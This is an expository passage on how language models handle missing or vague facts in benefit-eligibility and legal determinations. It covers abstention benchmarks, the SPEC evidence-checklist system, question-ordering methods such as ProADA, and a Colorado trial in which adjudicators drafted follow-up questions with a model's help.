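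A model that fails to detect missing facts needs a better list of conditions, but one that detects them and answers anyway needs a step that makes it stop. Gu and colleagues trained models to write "answerable" or "unanswerable" first, and to stop if they wrote "unanswerable". After that training, a model that detected missing facts withheld its answer nearly every time. An agency that uses a closed model can't retrain it this way, but it can still ask the model whether the facts are sufficient before asking for a determination.

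Reasoning isn't necessarily the obstacle, since it cut GPT-5.5's basic error rate from 34.2 to 1.7 percent in the October experiment with paired medical cases. There, the model had to say which case the facts could settle, whereas most AbstentionBench questions just ask for the answer. Reasoning may help mainly when the model's task is to judge whether the facts are sufficient, though the difference may also come from the models, which are more than a year apart.

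### What an instruction gains and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. In a small test from November 2026, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the uncovered parts, but on none after the prompt included a sentence telling it to stay within the material. The same change cut the rate for the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 90 to 6 percent, but the model also began to withhold answers on 7 percent of the covered parts. The remaining errors tended to overstate the material. For instance, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5".

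Li and Gu told the model in two sentences to answer if the information was sufficient and to abstain if it wasn't. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 78.7 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 47.8 percent, while its score on answerable ones fell only from 92.1 to 90 percent.

Afane and colleagues used a longer prompt. They told each model to output "Inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to name the missing facts, to verify every statutory requirement, and to check deadlines and thresholds. They also told it to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough, unless the case indicated otherwise, because the benchmark wasn't about those routine conditions.

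| System | Complete: before | Complete: after | Undetermined: before | Undetermined: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

GPT 5.2 improved most on undetermined cases, but it lost 17 points on complete ones, and each needless "inconclusive" keeps a claimant waiting. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both, though it still guessed in more than half of the undetermined cases. Because the prompt changed several things, the effects of individual instructions can't be separated. The assumption about availability and wages may well have helped Sonnet with the complete cases by removing a reason to answer "inconclusive".

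*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, February 2026), an earlier medical test, showed the same tension. It asked eight models whether a patient met a scoring threshold and allowed "unable to determine" as an answer. The missing information could change the result in some files but not in others. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 11 percent of the undetermined cases. Telling it to think step by step raised this to 57 percent, and also encouraging it to consider "unable to determine" brought no further improvement. Across all the models, 81.6 percent of errors in the step-by-step condition came from assuming a plausible value for a missing item, close to the Korean share.

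In Watanabe and colleagues' tests, models and prompts that did better on undetermined cases tended to do worse on files whose gaps didn't matter. Between the plain prompt and the most cautious one, Llama 4 Maverick rose from 64 to 86 percent on undetermined cases and fell from 81 to 62 percent on the others. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 43 to 67 percent on undetermined cases and still decided every case that the available facts settled. Its results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that fewer premature judgments inevitably mean more unnecessary abstention. Each of these percentages rests on about 30 cases at most, so small differences mean little.

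Results for the newest models are sparse and come from other subjects. *EarthRecord* (2026), a November benchmark on satellite images, includes 12 questions with insufficient evidence, and each model attempted them three times. GPT-6 Astra withheld an answer in all 36 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35 and the older Gemini 3 Flash in 5. GPT-6 Astra's larger problem on this test was declining too often. It withheld an answer in 38.8 percent of attempts at recognition questions that did have one, compared with 4.2 percent for Opus 5.5, and it mostly did so without opening an image.

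Other recent models still guess. One question in *UtilityBench* (October 2026) describes two people who approached a man in a bar and asks which of them was a prostitute, though nothing in the question indicates which. GPT-5.6 Sol picked one of them, while Gemini 3.6 Flash replied that it couldn't answer. An agency can't assume that a new model will err in the same direction as the last one, even if the same company made both.

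### How SPEC checks a file

To reduce one error without increasing the other, Afane and colleagues built a sufficiency check called SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists). It splits the work among several calls to a model, in this case Sonnet 4.5, and each call receives the output of the earlier ones. The first is a planning call, which reads the question and writes tailored instructions for the later stages. A retrieval stage then copies the relevant passages from the statutes and guidance word for word and is not allowed to draw conclusions.

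The next three calls, which the researchers refer to as agents, do the checking. The first turns the passages into a checklist of required elements, factors to consider and principles from case law. For the pay-cut case, the list would include an unreasonable reduction, an objection to the new pay, and factors such as the employer's finances and the treatment of colleagues. This agent doesn't assess whether the worker satisfies any of them.

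The second agent compares the list with the file. It marks an item "satisfied" and quotes the supporting words, or marks it "unaddressed" if the file doesn't mention it or gives incomplete information. It then decides whether each unaddressed item is critical, meaning that a statute or court decision requires it or that it could change the outcome. In the pay-cut case, the agent should mark the objection as unaddressed and critical.

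The third agent reviews both earlier results and can overturn them. It also checks whether a missing fact can reasonably be inferred from the stated ones. Here it should find that quitting within a week doesn't imply an objection. If no critical gap remains, SPEC makes a determination. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive" with a list of the missing facts, which the adjudicator can use for fact-finding.

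Afane and colleagues define the gaps with a formula:

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by facts F in q}

The system should decide a case only if every requirement has adequate support from the facts in the case description.

Taken literally, the formula gives the wrong answer for ineligible claimants. The worker in the earlier example earned only $1,900, which doesn't satisfy the earnings requirement. That requirement therefore belongs to G, and the system would have to answer "inconclusive" even though the claim clearly fails. SPEC got 90 percent of the ineligible cases right, so the agents evidently don't follow the formula literally.

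Three-valued logic avoids the problem by keeping "not met" separate from "unknown", and the Korean benchmark works this way.

SPEC accepts a stated fact unless another statement contradicts it, so it doesn't require payslips to prove an undisputed wage. An unstated fact stays unknown. SPEC must not treat silence as evidence that something didn't happen, or assume that a missing fact favors either side. This approach suits a file still under investigation, but it can't settle a case in which the agency has asked everyone and still lacks the fact, because the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof.

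Another of its principles, a stricter one, is that if a statute requires the adjudicator to consider particular factors and the file omits them, the gap prevents a determination. In the pay-cut case, those factors could include the treatment of colleagues, the state of the economy and the employer's accounts. A system that insisted on all of them would rarely finish a pay-cut claim. The second agent can mark a factor as irrelevant to the case, so the results depend heavily on how well it judges relevance.

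SPEC scored 89 percent on both complete and undetermined questions. The fairest comparison is with Sonnet 4.5 under the longer instructions, because SPEC uses the same model. That setup scored 90 percent on complete questions and 44 percent on undetermined ones, so SPEC doubled the second figure at almost no cost to the first. Afane and colleagues then removed or merged parts of the system to see what each contributed:

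| Version | Complete | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed prompts instead of tailored ones | 86% | 83% |
| Listing and checking in one agent | 85% | 73% |
| Checking and review in one agent | 85% | 70% |
| All three tasks in one agent | 83% | 75% |

They give the reviewing agent the most credit, because the score on undetermined cases fell furthest when they merged it with the checker. But the single-agent version has no separate reviewer either, and it scored 75 percent. With 139 undetermined cases, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. The table gives stronger evidence that even a single agent does better when it has to list the requirements and check them. It recognised 75 percent of the undetermined cases, compared with 44 percent for the same model with ordinary instructions. An agency with a small budget could start with the single-agent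 version.

More elaborate prompting without a checklist did worse. Afane and colleagues tried five established methods on GPT 5.2, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of the model. All five used the longer instructions. With those instructions alone, GPT 5.2 had recognised 90 percent of the undetermined cases, but with the added methods it recognised only 49 to 64 percent. When the researchers also told it to identify gaps explicitly, it recognised 84 to 96 percent, but its accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50 and 74 percent.

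SPEC's balance also depends on the model that runs it. It leaned toward deciding with Gemini 3 and toward withholding a decision with GPT 5.2. The matching scores of 89 percent come from one combination of system and model. SPEC also costs more to run than a single prompt because it uses several calls per case.

### Why step-by-step prompting failed in Korea

Seo and colleagues tried an approach that sounds like SPEC. They described the guideline's layout to the models, from general caveats through headings and tables to footnotes, and told them to check each condition step by step at each level. None of the six models' results changed significantly.

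One likely reason is that the basic Korean prompt already allowed the models to withhold an answer. In Colorado, the longer instructions introduced that permission along with other guidance, so part of the improvement there came from adding it.

The Korean errors also seem to arise before any checking begins. The largest group came from ignoring the headings that state the purpose of treatment. The same regimen can appear under both "palliative" and "maintenance" with different conditions, and the insurer pays only for the purpose under which the regimen is listed. A model that skips the heading may check every condition on the wrong list. Another of the team's experiments supports this explanation. When they converted the guideline from its original PDF to plain structured text, the accuracy of the two Claude models fell by more than 10 points, presumably because the conversion lost some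 of the meaning carried by the layout.

SPEC lists the requirements in a separate stage, with instructions to copy whole passages and draw no conclusions. The Korean models had to find the conditions, check them and decide in one response, with only one sentence of reasoning in the output. Colorado's guidance is also easier to work from, since it already lists the facts that matter for each way of leaving a job. A separate listing stage might find the footnotes that the Korean models missed, or it might miss them for the same reasons. It would be safer for a specialist to write the list of conditions once for each regimen and have the model check files against it.

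The statistics leave some room as well. With 222 cases per model, a gain of a few points could have gone undetected.

### When most files are incomplete

Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be even larger in practice. Their benchmark is about half undetermined, while human adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of claims, a figure they take from Magesh and colleagues. Their own scores allow a check of this prediction. If p is the share of undetermined files, overall accuracy is

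p × (accuracy on undetermined files) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on complete files).

For GPT 5.2 with the longer instructions, this gives 0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.68, or about 0.87. SPEC stays at 0.89 whatever the mix, because its two scores are equal. The same calculation for other setups gives:

| Setup | Benchmark mix | 87% undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |
| GPT 5.2, longer instructions | 80% | 87% |
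| Gemini 3, longer instructions | 75% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer instructions | 64% | 50% |
| GPT 5.2, basic prompt | 54% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 42% | 18% |
| "Undetermined" for every file | 56% | 87% |

The prediction holds for every model with the basic prompt, and for Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5 with the longer instructions. It fails for the strongest competitor, instructed GPT 5.2. SPEC's lead over that model shrinks from nine points to two, because GPT 5.2 is weak on complete files and the mix contains few of them. One of the five elaborate methods, which explores several lines of reasoning and was also explicitly told to find gaps, would overtake SPEC with about 90 percent, although it got only 53 percent of the complete cases right.

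Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, as the last row of the table shows. A program that ignores the file and always prints "undetermined" would match instructed GPT 5.2 on that measure, but it would be useless because it would never decide a claim.

Of 1,000 claims, 870 (87 percent) would be undetermined and 130 complete. SPEC would decide about 116 of the complete claims correctly and guess on about 96 of the undetermined ones. Instructed GPT 5.2 would decide about 88 correctly and guess on 87. SPEC would therefore decide roughly 27 more claims correctly but guess on nine more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong decision does compared with a delay. The 87 percent is an uncertain estimate of how many claims are undetermined, because it measures how often adjudicators looked for more facts, and some of those files may already have contained enough.

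### Gaps made by hand

In both benchmarks, researchers created the undetermined cases by leaving facts out. The Korean cases are short lists of attributes, and the Colorado cases are tidy paragraphs like the pay-cut example. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (June 2026), Lou and Shin object that legal benchmarks generally use facts that experts have selected and ordered. People without a lawyer leave out material facts, bury others in a long story and add details with no legal effect. Lou and Shin therefore regard benchmark scores as an upper limit on what such people can expect. In a small experiment, they surrounded 100 law-exam questions with irrelevant sentences about scenery, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell.

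A deliberately removed fact can be harder to notice than a naturally missing one, because clean prose can make an incomplete case look finished, while a confused letter gives readers a reason to be careful. But a checklist is more likely to catch the removed fact. The Colorado researchers used the same guidance that SPEC's requirements come from to help write their cases, so a withheld fact usually corresponds to an item on the list.

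Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real gaps are messier and propose testing SPEC on actual adjudication records. In such a record, the worker might have written, "My manager knew how I felt about it." SPEC's second agent would presumably mark the objection "unaddressed", as it would if the worker had written nothing. An adjudicator who saw only that label wouldn't know there was a sentence worth asking about.

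## Asking for the missing fact

SPEC, the sufficiency check from the Colorado study, ends with a list of gaps that someone still has to fill. In the pay-cut case, that means finding out whether the worker objected before leaving. A language model could draft the question for an adjudicator or ask the worker directly. Either way, it has to identify that a fact is needed, choose a question that will bring it out, and stop once it has enough information. A model can do one of these without the others. It might detect that the file contains no objection but then ask about the worker's new job, or ask a good question but keep asking after the reply has settled the claim.

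Some systems give these abilities to separate parts. In *MediQ* (2024), a medical benchmark, one model plays a patient and another plays a doctor who starts with only some of the facts. *ALFA* (2025) describes the doctor's side as three modules, where one decides whether to continue, another writes the next question and the third makes the diagnosis. The researchers changed only the question-writing module, so that changes in diagnostic accuracy would reflect the quality of the questions.

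### Which question comes first

Suppose a claim must meet three conditions, and all three are unclear from the file. The office knows from past claims that the conditions fail independently, in 50, 20 and 10 percent of cases. It asks about one condition at a time and stops at the first failure.

If the office starts with the likeliest failure, it always asks the first question. It asks the second only in the 50 percent of cases that pass the first, and the third only in the 40 percent that pass both. The average number of questions is

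1 + 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.9.

In the reverse order, the average is

1 + 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 2.62.

The better order reduces the number of questions only for claimants the office will refuse. The 36 percent who qualify (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) have to answer all three questions in either order. For the other 64 percent, the average falls from about 2.4 questions to 1.3.

If each exchange by post takes a week, asking three questions one at a time makes a claimant who qualifies wait three weeks. Putting all three in one letter would cut the wait to a week, although every claimant would then have to answer all three. Asking one question at a time suits a phone call or an online chat, where replies are immediate, but by post a single list is usually better for claimants who qualify.

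The order also depends on how long each answer takes to get. The general rule is to divide each condition's chance of failure by the time needed to get its answer, and to start with the highest result. Suppose the condition most likely to fail requires a reply from the employer, which takes seven days, while the other two answers take a day each. Asking the employer first takes 7 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 7.9 days on average, while asking the employer last takes 1 + 0.8 + (0.8 × 0.9 × 7) = 6.84 days. When "or" joins the conditions, the office can stop asking once one is met, so it should start with the one most likely to be met.

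Few offices will have reliable failure rates for every condition. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the structure of the rules instead. The system checks whether police agencies may process or share personal data under European law. If the facts satisfy none of the rules, it turns each applicable rule into a decision tree and works through its conditions. It then ranks the rules by how far the check got and asks the user about the conditions that weren't met.

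In an unemployment claim, this method would put a question about the objection first if that were the last condition left to settle for the pay-cut ground, and would leave grounds with little support in the file until later. The shortcut is sensible, but the ranking can depend on the order a programmer happened to list the conditions in.

### How ProADA finds its next question

In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) use a program to find which facts are missing. Before the conversation begins, their system, ProADA, has GPT-4o read the plain-English requirements for each benefit and write a short program that returns "eligible" or "ineligible". The program looks up facts about the household in a table, which is empty at the start.

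The first lookup therefore fails, which would normally crash the program. ProADA catches the error and passes the name of the missing fact to a language model, along with the requirements and the conversation so far. The model writes a question, such as "Are you a homeless or a runaway youth?" When the user replies, the model converts the reply into a value that the program accepts and adds it to the table. ProADA then runs the program again, repeating the cycle until the program returns a result for every benefit.

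The instructions to GPT-4o forbid default values. A default would fill in the missing fact, so no error would occur and the user would never see the question. The program also skips questions that earlier answers make irrelevant. For example, one New York training scheme accepts young people who are out of work and belong to any of several groups, including former foster children and members of households on food assistance. Once a user says they were in foster care, the program does not need to look up food assistance.

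But the first value the program can't find isn't always a material fact. Under the invented benefit with two income limits, a program that looks up the child before the income would ask about the child even when the family qualifies either way. Trying both values before asking would prevent this unnecessary question.

Toles and colleagues tested ProADA on BeNYfits, their benchmark of 82 benefits available in New York City. A model plays a member of an invented household, and the system under test can ask up to 100 questions before it decides which benefits the household qualifies for. Some setups used ReAct, a standard method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step. The F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100 and are averages across two sets of households.

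| Setup | F1 score | Questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 36.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple prompt | 33.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, simple prompt | 40.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ReAct | 42.2 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 35.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o, ProADA | 55.6 | 16.5 |

With ReAct, GPT-4o asked almost 16 questions and did no better than a coin toss. With simple prompts, the smaller Llama model stopped too early, after about six questions, while the larger one often reached the limit without deciding.

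ProADA improved the score with almost no extra questions, but 55.6 is still poor. In a set of households that covered as many reasons for qualifying or failing as possible, ProADA found only 39 percent of the benefits they were entitled to. In a second set, which resembled the city's population, it was right about 86.8 percent of the time, but a program that always answered "ineligible" would have been right about 84.5 percent of the time. One of the researchers did the task by hand for 39 household-benefit pairs and got 89.7 percent right. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

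### Asking as a separate skill

Earlier conversational tests were less demanding. Toles and colleagues point out that ShARC, a 2018 benchmark on interpreting written rules in conversation, required only yes-or-no questions. By 2024, researchers were testing models on rules that real offices used to screen applicants.

*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) tested eight models on applications for free legal help with housing problems in Missouri. Each model received 16 tenants' stories and the intake rules of three legal-aid programs. For each story and program, it had to accept the applicant, deny them or ask a question. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1, though the researchers had refined their prompt on that model. Across all 384 answers, the models asked 83 unnecessary questions, wrongly accepted 49 applicants and wrongly denied only three.

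The prompt was meant to strike that balance. Its main purpose was to avoid turning away anyone who qualified, and an extra question adds little time to an online form that takes about five minutes. Even so, a legal-aid attorney who read 11 longer conversations with GPT-4 Turbo found that 63 percent lacked follow-up questions that would have improved the intake. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to take the case, which was more than the tool needed for screening.

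*QuestBench* (2025) gave models problems that lacked a fact and tested whether they could identify the right one to ask for. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose correctly on 98 percent of one set of school mathematics problems and 91.3 percent of another, but on only 49.9 percent of logic problems and 42.3 percent of planning problems. An eligibility rule with several interlocking conditions is probably more like the logic problems. These results are also old, but they show that a model's ability to find the useful question can vary greatly with the type of problem.

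In *MediQ*, GPT-4 and Llama 3 struggled to gather the facts they needed for medical decisions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) notes that, on the same benchmark, telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. This may be because irrelevant questions lengthen the conversation without revealing the fact that matters.

In *LexPilot*, a more recent paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on legal disputes. They turned 432 Chinese civil judgments into pairs of simulated consultations, one complete and one without the facts the dispute depended on. For each incomplete consultation, they constructed two kinds of three-question follow-up conversation, one that recovered the missing facts and one that asked about something else. The models then predicted the court's verdict. Their predictions scored 1 for perfect agreement with the court and 0 for agreement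 no better than chance.

| Follow-up conversation | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that found the facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| No questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Questions about something else | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |

For all three models, questions about something other than the missing fact were worse than no questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.518 when it chose its own questions and 0.646 when it read the complete consultation from the start, so choosing its own questions gave it much of the possible benefit.

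Zhang, Li and colleagues also measured separately whether models notice a missing fact and whether they choose a useful question. Claude Opus 5 failed to notice the gap in 16.4 percent of the incomplete consultations, and treated 38.7 percent of the complete ones as if something were missing. In another test, it was told that a fact was missing and that it had to ask a question, but it still produced no useful question in two attempts for 25.8 percent of the cases. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in Chinese law, was better than the general-purpose Qwen3.8-Max at recognising both complete and incomplete consultations, but it failed to write a useful question in 38.3 percent of cases, compared with 32.1 percent for Qwen. An agency that tests only whether a model notices gaps could therefore choose the one that asks worse questions.

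People without legal training need the help. In a pilot study for the same benchmark, 16 students read about real disputes and then described them from memory as if asking for advice. The law students included 86.6 percent of the decisive facts and the others included 68.1 percent, although the two groups' messages were similar in length.

In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients in 461 Chinese and American cases. Each model had up to ten turns with the client before it wrote a legal memo. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, covered 83.7 percent of the relevant facts but met only 57.6 percent of the experts' requirements for follow-up and checking questions. A talkative client may volunteer most of the story, so a model can write a full memo without checking the doubtful parts.

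The simulated clients were of four types but had the same underlying facts. Models did worse with withdrawn clients, who said little, and with dependent ones, who relied on the lawyer to tell them what mattered. Models had much less trouble with clients who argued. A benefits office that tests its system only on cooperative claimants will overestimate how well it works for people who are ashamed, frightened or unsure what to say.

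### The Colorado trial

The trial by Magesh and colleagues used real claims and working adjudicators, whereas the benchmarks above rely on simulated people. The researchers had watched adjudicators at the Colorado agency and found that many kept personal banks of questions, often in spreadsheets, which they copied and edited for each claim. The researchers hoped a model would save some of that work and help less experienced staff spot what to ask.

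One part of the tool suggested topics for follow-up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator chose among them and could add instructions, and the second part then drafted questions for the adjudicator to edit. Claimants' data could not leave the agency's secure system, so both parts were versions of Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run inside it. The researchers trained the second part on 46,000 examples from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

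Eight adjudicators then worked on 200 past claims, all involving a worker who had quit. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator switched between using the tool and working without it from week to week. One was promoted partway through and didn't finish, which left 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written either draft.

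Adjudicators asked for more information in 87 percent of claims, both with and without the tool. That figure shouldn't be applied to unemployment claims in general, because the sample contained no cases that began as layoffs, and undisputed layoffs need little fact-finding. The tool also didn't save a meaningful amount of time. Drafting was four seconds faster on average, which could easily be chance. Some quick claims became quicker, but in complicated ones the time spent editing offset the time saved on the first draft.

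The reviewers' preferences were as follows:

| Comparison | Reviewers' preference | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool or adjudicator alone | No significant difference | 750 |
| Adjudicator with the tool or unedited model draft | Adjudicator with the tool | 202 |
| Unedited model draft or the questions originally sent | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 90 |
| Adjudicator alone or the questions originally sent | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 105 |

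The preference for the adjudicators' drafts over the original questions was statistically significant, but the preference for the model's drafts wasn't. If the agency had compared the tool only with its old records, it might have credited the model with an improvement that the adjudicators achieved without it. A satisfaction survey would have been just as misleading, because all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, although only half thought it saved time.

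Magesh and colleagues give three possible explanations for why the unaided adjudicators did so well. The agency hadn't chosen them at random, so they may have been more skilled than their average colleague. The trial also gave them better working conditions, with no backlog pressure and the relevant information on one screen. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

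The trial can't show whether skill or working conditions made the difference. If it was skill, the tool could help weaker staff, but if it was working conditions, a better screen and a smaller backlog might achieve as much without a model. The researchers expect the tool to be most useful when claims surge and an agency has to hire inexperienced people quickly, but the trial didn't test that.

One result suggests that the tool could make adjudicators more consistent. Two adjudicators who said it often helped them find new topics asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unassisted ones. Their unassisted drafts had been worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Consistency matters to claimants because their chances shouldn't depend on who handles the file. But the finding rests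 on two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers.

Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and discarded it almost completely only 1 percent of the time. Because the claims were old, nobody sent the new questions to a worker or an employer. The trial therefore measured which questions reviewers preferred, but it couldn't show whether those questions would have brought out the missing fact or led to a faster decision.

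### What a question costs the claimant

When adjudicators in the trial followed up, the tool raised the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3. This increase is a small burden if the extra questions fit into a letter the agency was already going to send, but a new round of questions is far more serious because it may delay the worker's payment by weeks.

Magesh and colleagues suggest using a model while applicants are still filling in the form. If a worker writes that they quit over a pay cut, the form could immediately ask what they said to their employer about it. That would replace a letter sent weeks later, when the worker may remember less. The form would have to ask this only when a worker's answers made it relevant, or it would become longer for everyone.

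An agency can also deny a valid claim because a question went unanswered, as happened to the man in the Aragon case. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, and 950 of them meet a condition that their files don't mention. The agency writes to all of them and refuses anyone who doesn't reply. If 10 percent of the eligible claimants miss the letter, the agency wrongly denies 95 people. If it approved everyone without asking, it would wrongly approve 50.

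These invented numbers support rules like Medicaid's that let an agency accept an applicant's word, but they don't justify letting a model guess. They also show that a reminder, or a phone call after an unanswered letter, can prevent more errors than a better-worded question.

A question about a fact that can't change the determination carries the same danger and has no benefit. The system should therefore record which answers to each question would change the determination, and send no question without that record. If an adjudicator has already sent a question about an irrelevant fact, the claim shouldn't fail because the worker ignored it.

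### Leading questions

Asking a worker "Did you promptly object to the pay cut, as the rules require?" reveals which answer would help their claim, while "You carried on working at the new rate, didn't you?" pushes them toward an answer that would hurt it. It would be better to start with "What, if anything, did you say to your employer about the new rate before you left?" If the worker replies "I complained", the model can then ask when, to whom and in what words.

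Open questions leave the worker to guess how much detail the agency wants. A worker who says little may answer "not much" and lose a claim that a more specific question would have saved. A specific follow-up is fair as long as it doesn't suggest the answer. The adjudicator also needs to see the exact question beside the reply, because a bare "yes" to a leading question is weaker evidence than an account in the worker's own words.

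Models can also go wrong by adopting the other person's view of the case. In one consultation described by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, the client believed that an employer had underpaid a performance bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 percent of the facts, but it followed the client's theory without first checking whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus at all. A model in a benefits office could make the same mistake if it starts from the employer's word "misconduct" and asks only for details that would confirm it.

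Questions about amounts have a similar problem. In BeNYfits, some models asked, "Is your total annual income below $69,900?" Toles and colleagues call this inefficient because the actual figure could also settle eligibility for other benefits with different limits. The question also reveals the cut-off, which could tempt someone just above it to round down.

### When the person does not know

ProADA has no way to recover when a user answers "I don't know". Its program cannot represent uncertainty, so it could record that answer in the table as "no". Models that reason in prose, without a program, can also treat an unknown fact as settled. Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 on a dispute over a published photograph. The simulated client gave evasive answers about whether anyone could identify the person shown, but the model's memo treated the person as identifiable.

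A safer system would record a fact that nobody has asked about separately from one that the person can't supply. If the person answers "I don't know", the system can ask about the other unknown conditions, because one of them may settle the claim. It can also look for the missing fact elsewhere. A worker who can't remember what they told the manager may still have a text message from that week, and the manager may remember the conversation.

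If these attempts fail, more questions to the same person won't help. The system by Bouche-Pillon and colleagues classifies a case as "undecided" when the user can't add anything. An agency eventually has to decide the case by applying its rules on proof, but it can do that properly only if the record shows what it tried.

People also change their answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested simulated users who were vague at first, and others who gave a wrong or incomplete answer and then corrected it. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 with the vague users and to 0.450 with those who corrected themselves, even though the corrections came unprompted. After a correction, it would be safer for the model to replace the old value and apply the whole rule again than to amend its earlier conclusion. The file should still keep both answers with their dates. In the pay-cut case, an entry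 might read: "March 20: worker can't remember objecting. March 22: worker found a text to the manager refusing the new rate, sent March 3."

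## Vague facts and vague criteria

Once the worker finds the text message refusing the new rate, it is clear that they objected. The claim is still in doubt because the rule is loosely worded, and someone has to decide whether the pay cut was "unreasonable". Asking the worker about the cut again won't help, since the file already gives it to the dollar. A follow-up question could clarify "My manager knew how I felt about it", because there the worker's statement is vague. Afane and colleagues also separate unclear rules from insufficient facts, and they built SPEC for insufficient facts.

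### "About 20 hours a week"

By January 2027, states must start requiring many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, community service or similar activity. Suppose an applicant writes, "I work about 20 hours a week."

In the range method, the model replaces the vague figure with the lowest and highest values a reasonable reader could give it, and applies the rule to both. If the outcome is the same, the vagueness doesn't matter. If the outcomes differ, the model needs to ask about the figure. This is the earlier test of trying every possible value, limited to reasonable readings of what the person said.

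An average month has 52 ÷ 12 = 4.33 weeks. Allowing 10 percent either way gives these results:

| Statement | Hours a week | Hours a month | 80-hour condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 12" | 10.8 to 13.2 | 47 to 57 | not met by this work alone |
| "About 20" | 18 to 22 | 78 to 95 | unknown, so ask |
| "About 30" | 27 to 33 | 117 to 143 | met |

The two-hour shortfall at the low end would matter. The Federal Register's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) does the same calculation for a part-time student whose six credit hours equal 18 hours of study a week. The monthly total is 77.94 hours, and the rule treats falling short as "an appropriate outcome".

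The result depends heavily on the width of the range. The cut-off is 80 ÷ 4.33, or about 18.5 hours a week, so with a margin of 5 percent, "about 20" would mean 19 to 21 hours and the applicant would pass. A program can avoid choosing a width in advance by calculating how far off the stated figure would have to be to change the outcome. For "about 20" this is 8 percent, and for "about 30" it is 38 percent. An agency could then require a follow-up question whenever this percentage is below, say, 15, with a higher limit for people whose shifts vary. The agency should set that limit itself, because a model that picks its own range for each file could pick a narrow one and make a guess look like a calculation.

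The length of the month also adds some uncertainty, because the federal rule counts paid work by the hours actually worked that month, although it prescribes the 4.33 multiplier for credit hours. Three six-hour shifts a week come to 72 hours in a 28-day February and up to 90 in a month when each of the three workdays falls five times. "About 30" hours a week is enough even in February, since 27 hours a week would still come to 108.

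The program should check whether hours matter before asking about them. According to CMS's *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a presentation by the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, a monthly income of $580 satisfies the requirement however many hours the person worked. That is the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Someone who worked only 72 hours at $12 an hour would earn $864 and meet the requirement. The exact hours therefore matter mostly for people with little or no pay, such as volunteers and unpaid interns. For anyone else, it is probably better to ask what they earned last month, and often even that is unnecessary because states must first check the data they already have.

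Testing only the two ends of a range is enough when a higher value can only help the applicant. But Medicaid also has an upper limit on income, so the program has to test incomes around every cut-off within the range.

The method also works without numbers. "My manager knew how I felt about it" could mean that the worker refused the new rate, grumbled about it, or looked miserable. A refusal would meet the objection condition but a miserable look wouldn't, so the statement needs a follow-up question. If the worker wrote instead, "I told her I wouldn't accept it, on my first or second day at the new rate," the vague date wouldn't matter, because both days came before the worker left.

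### Why "unreasonable" stays open

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty of general words in borderline cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a family car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that better drafting can't remove this uncertainty entirely, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want to happen in the cases they didn't foresee.

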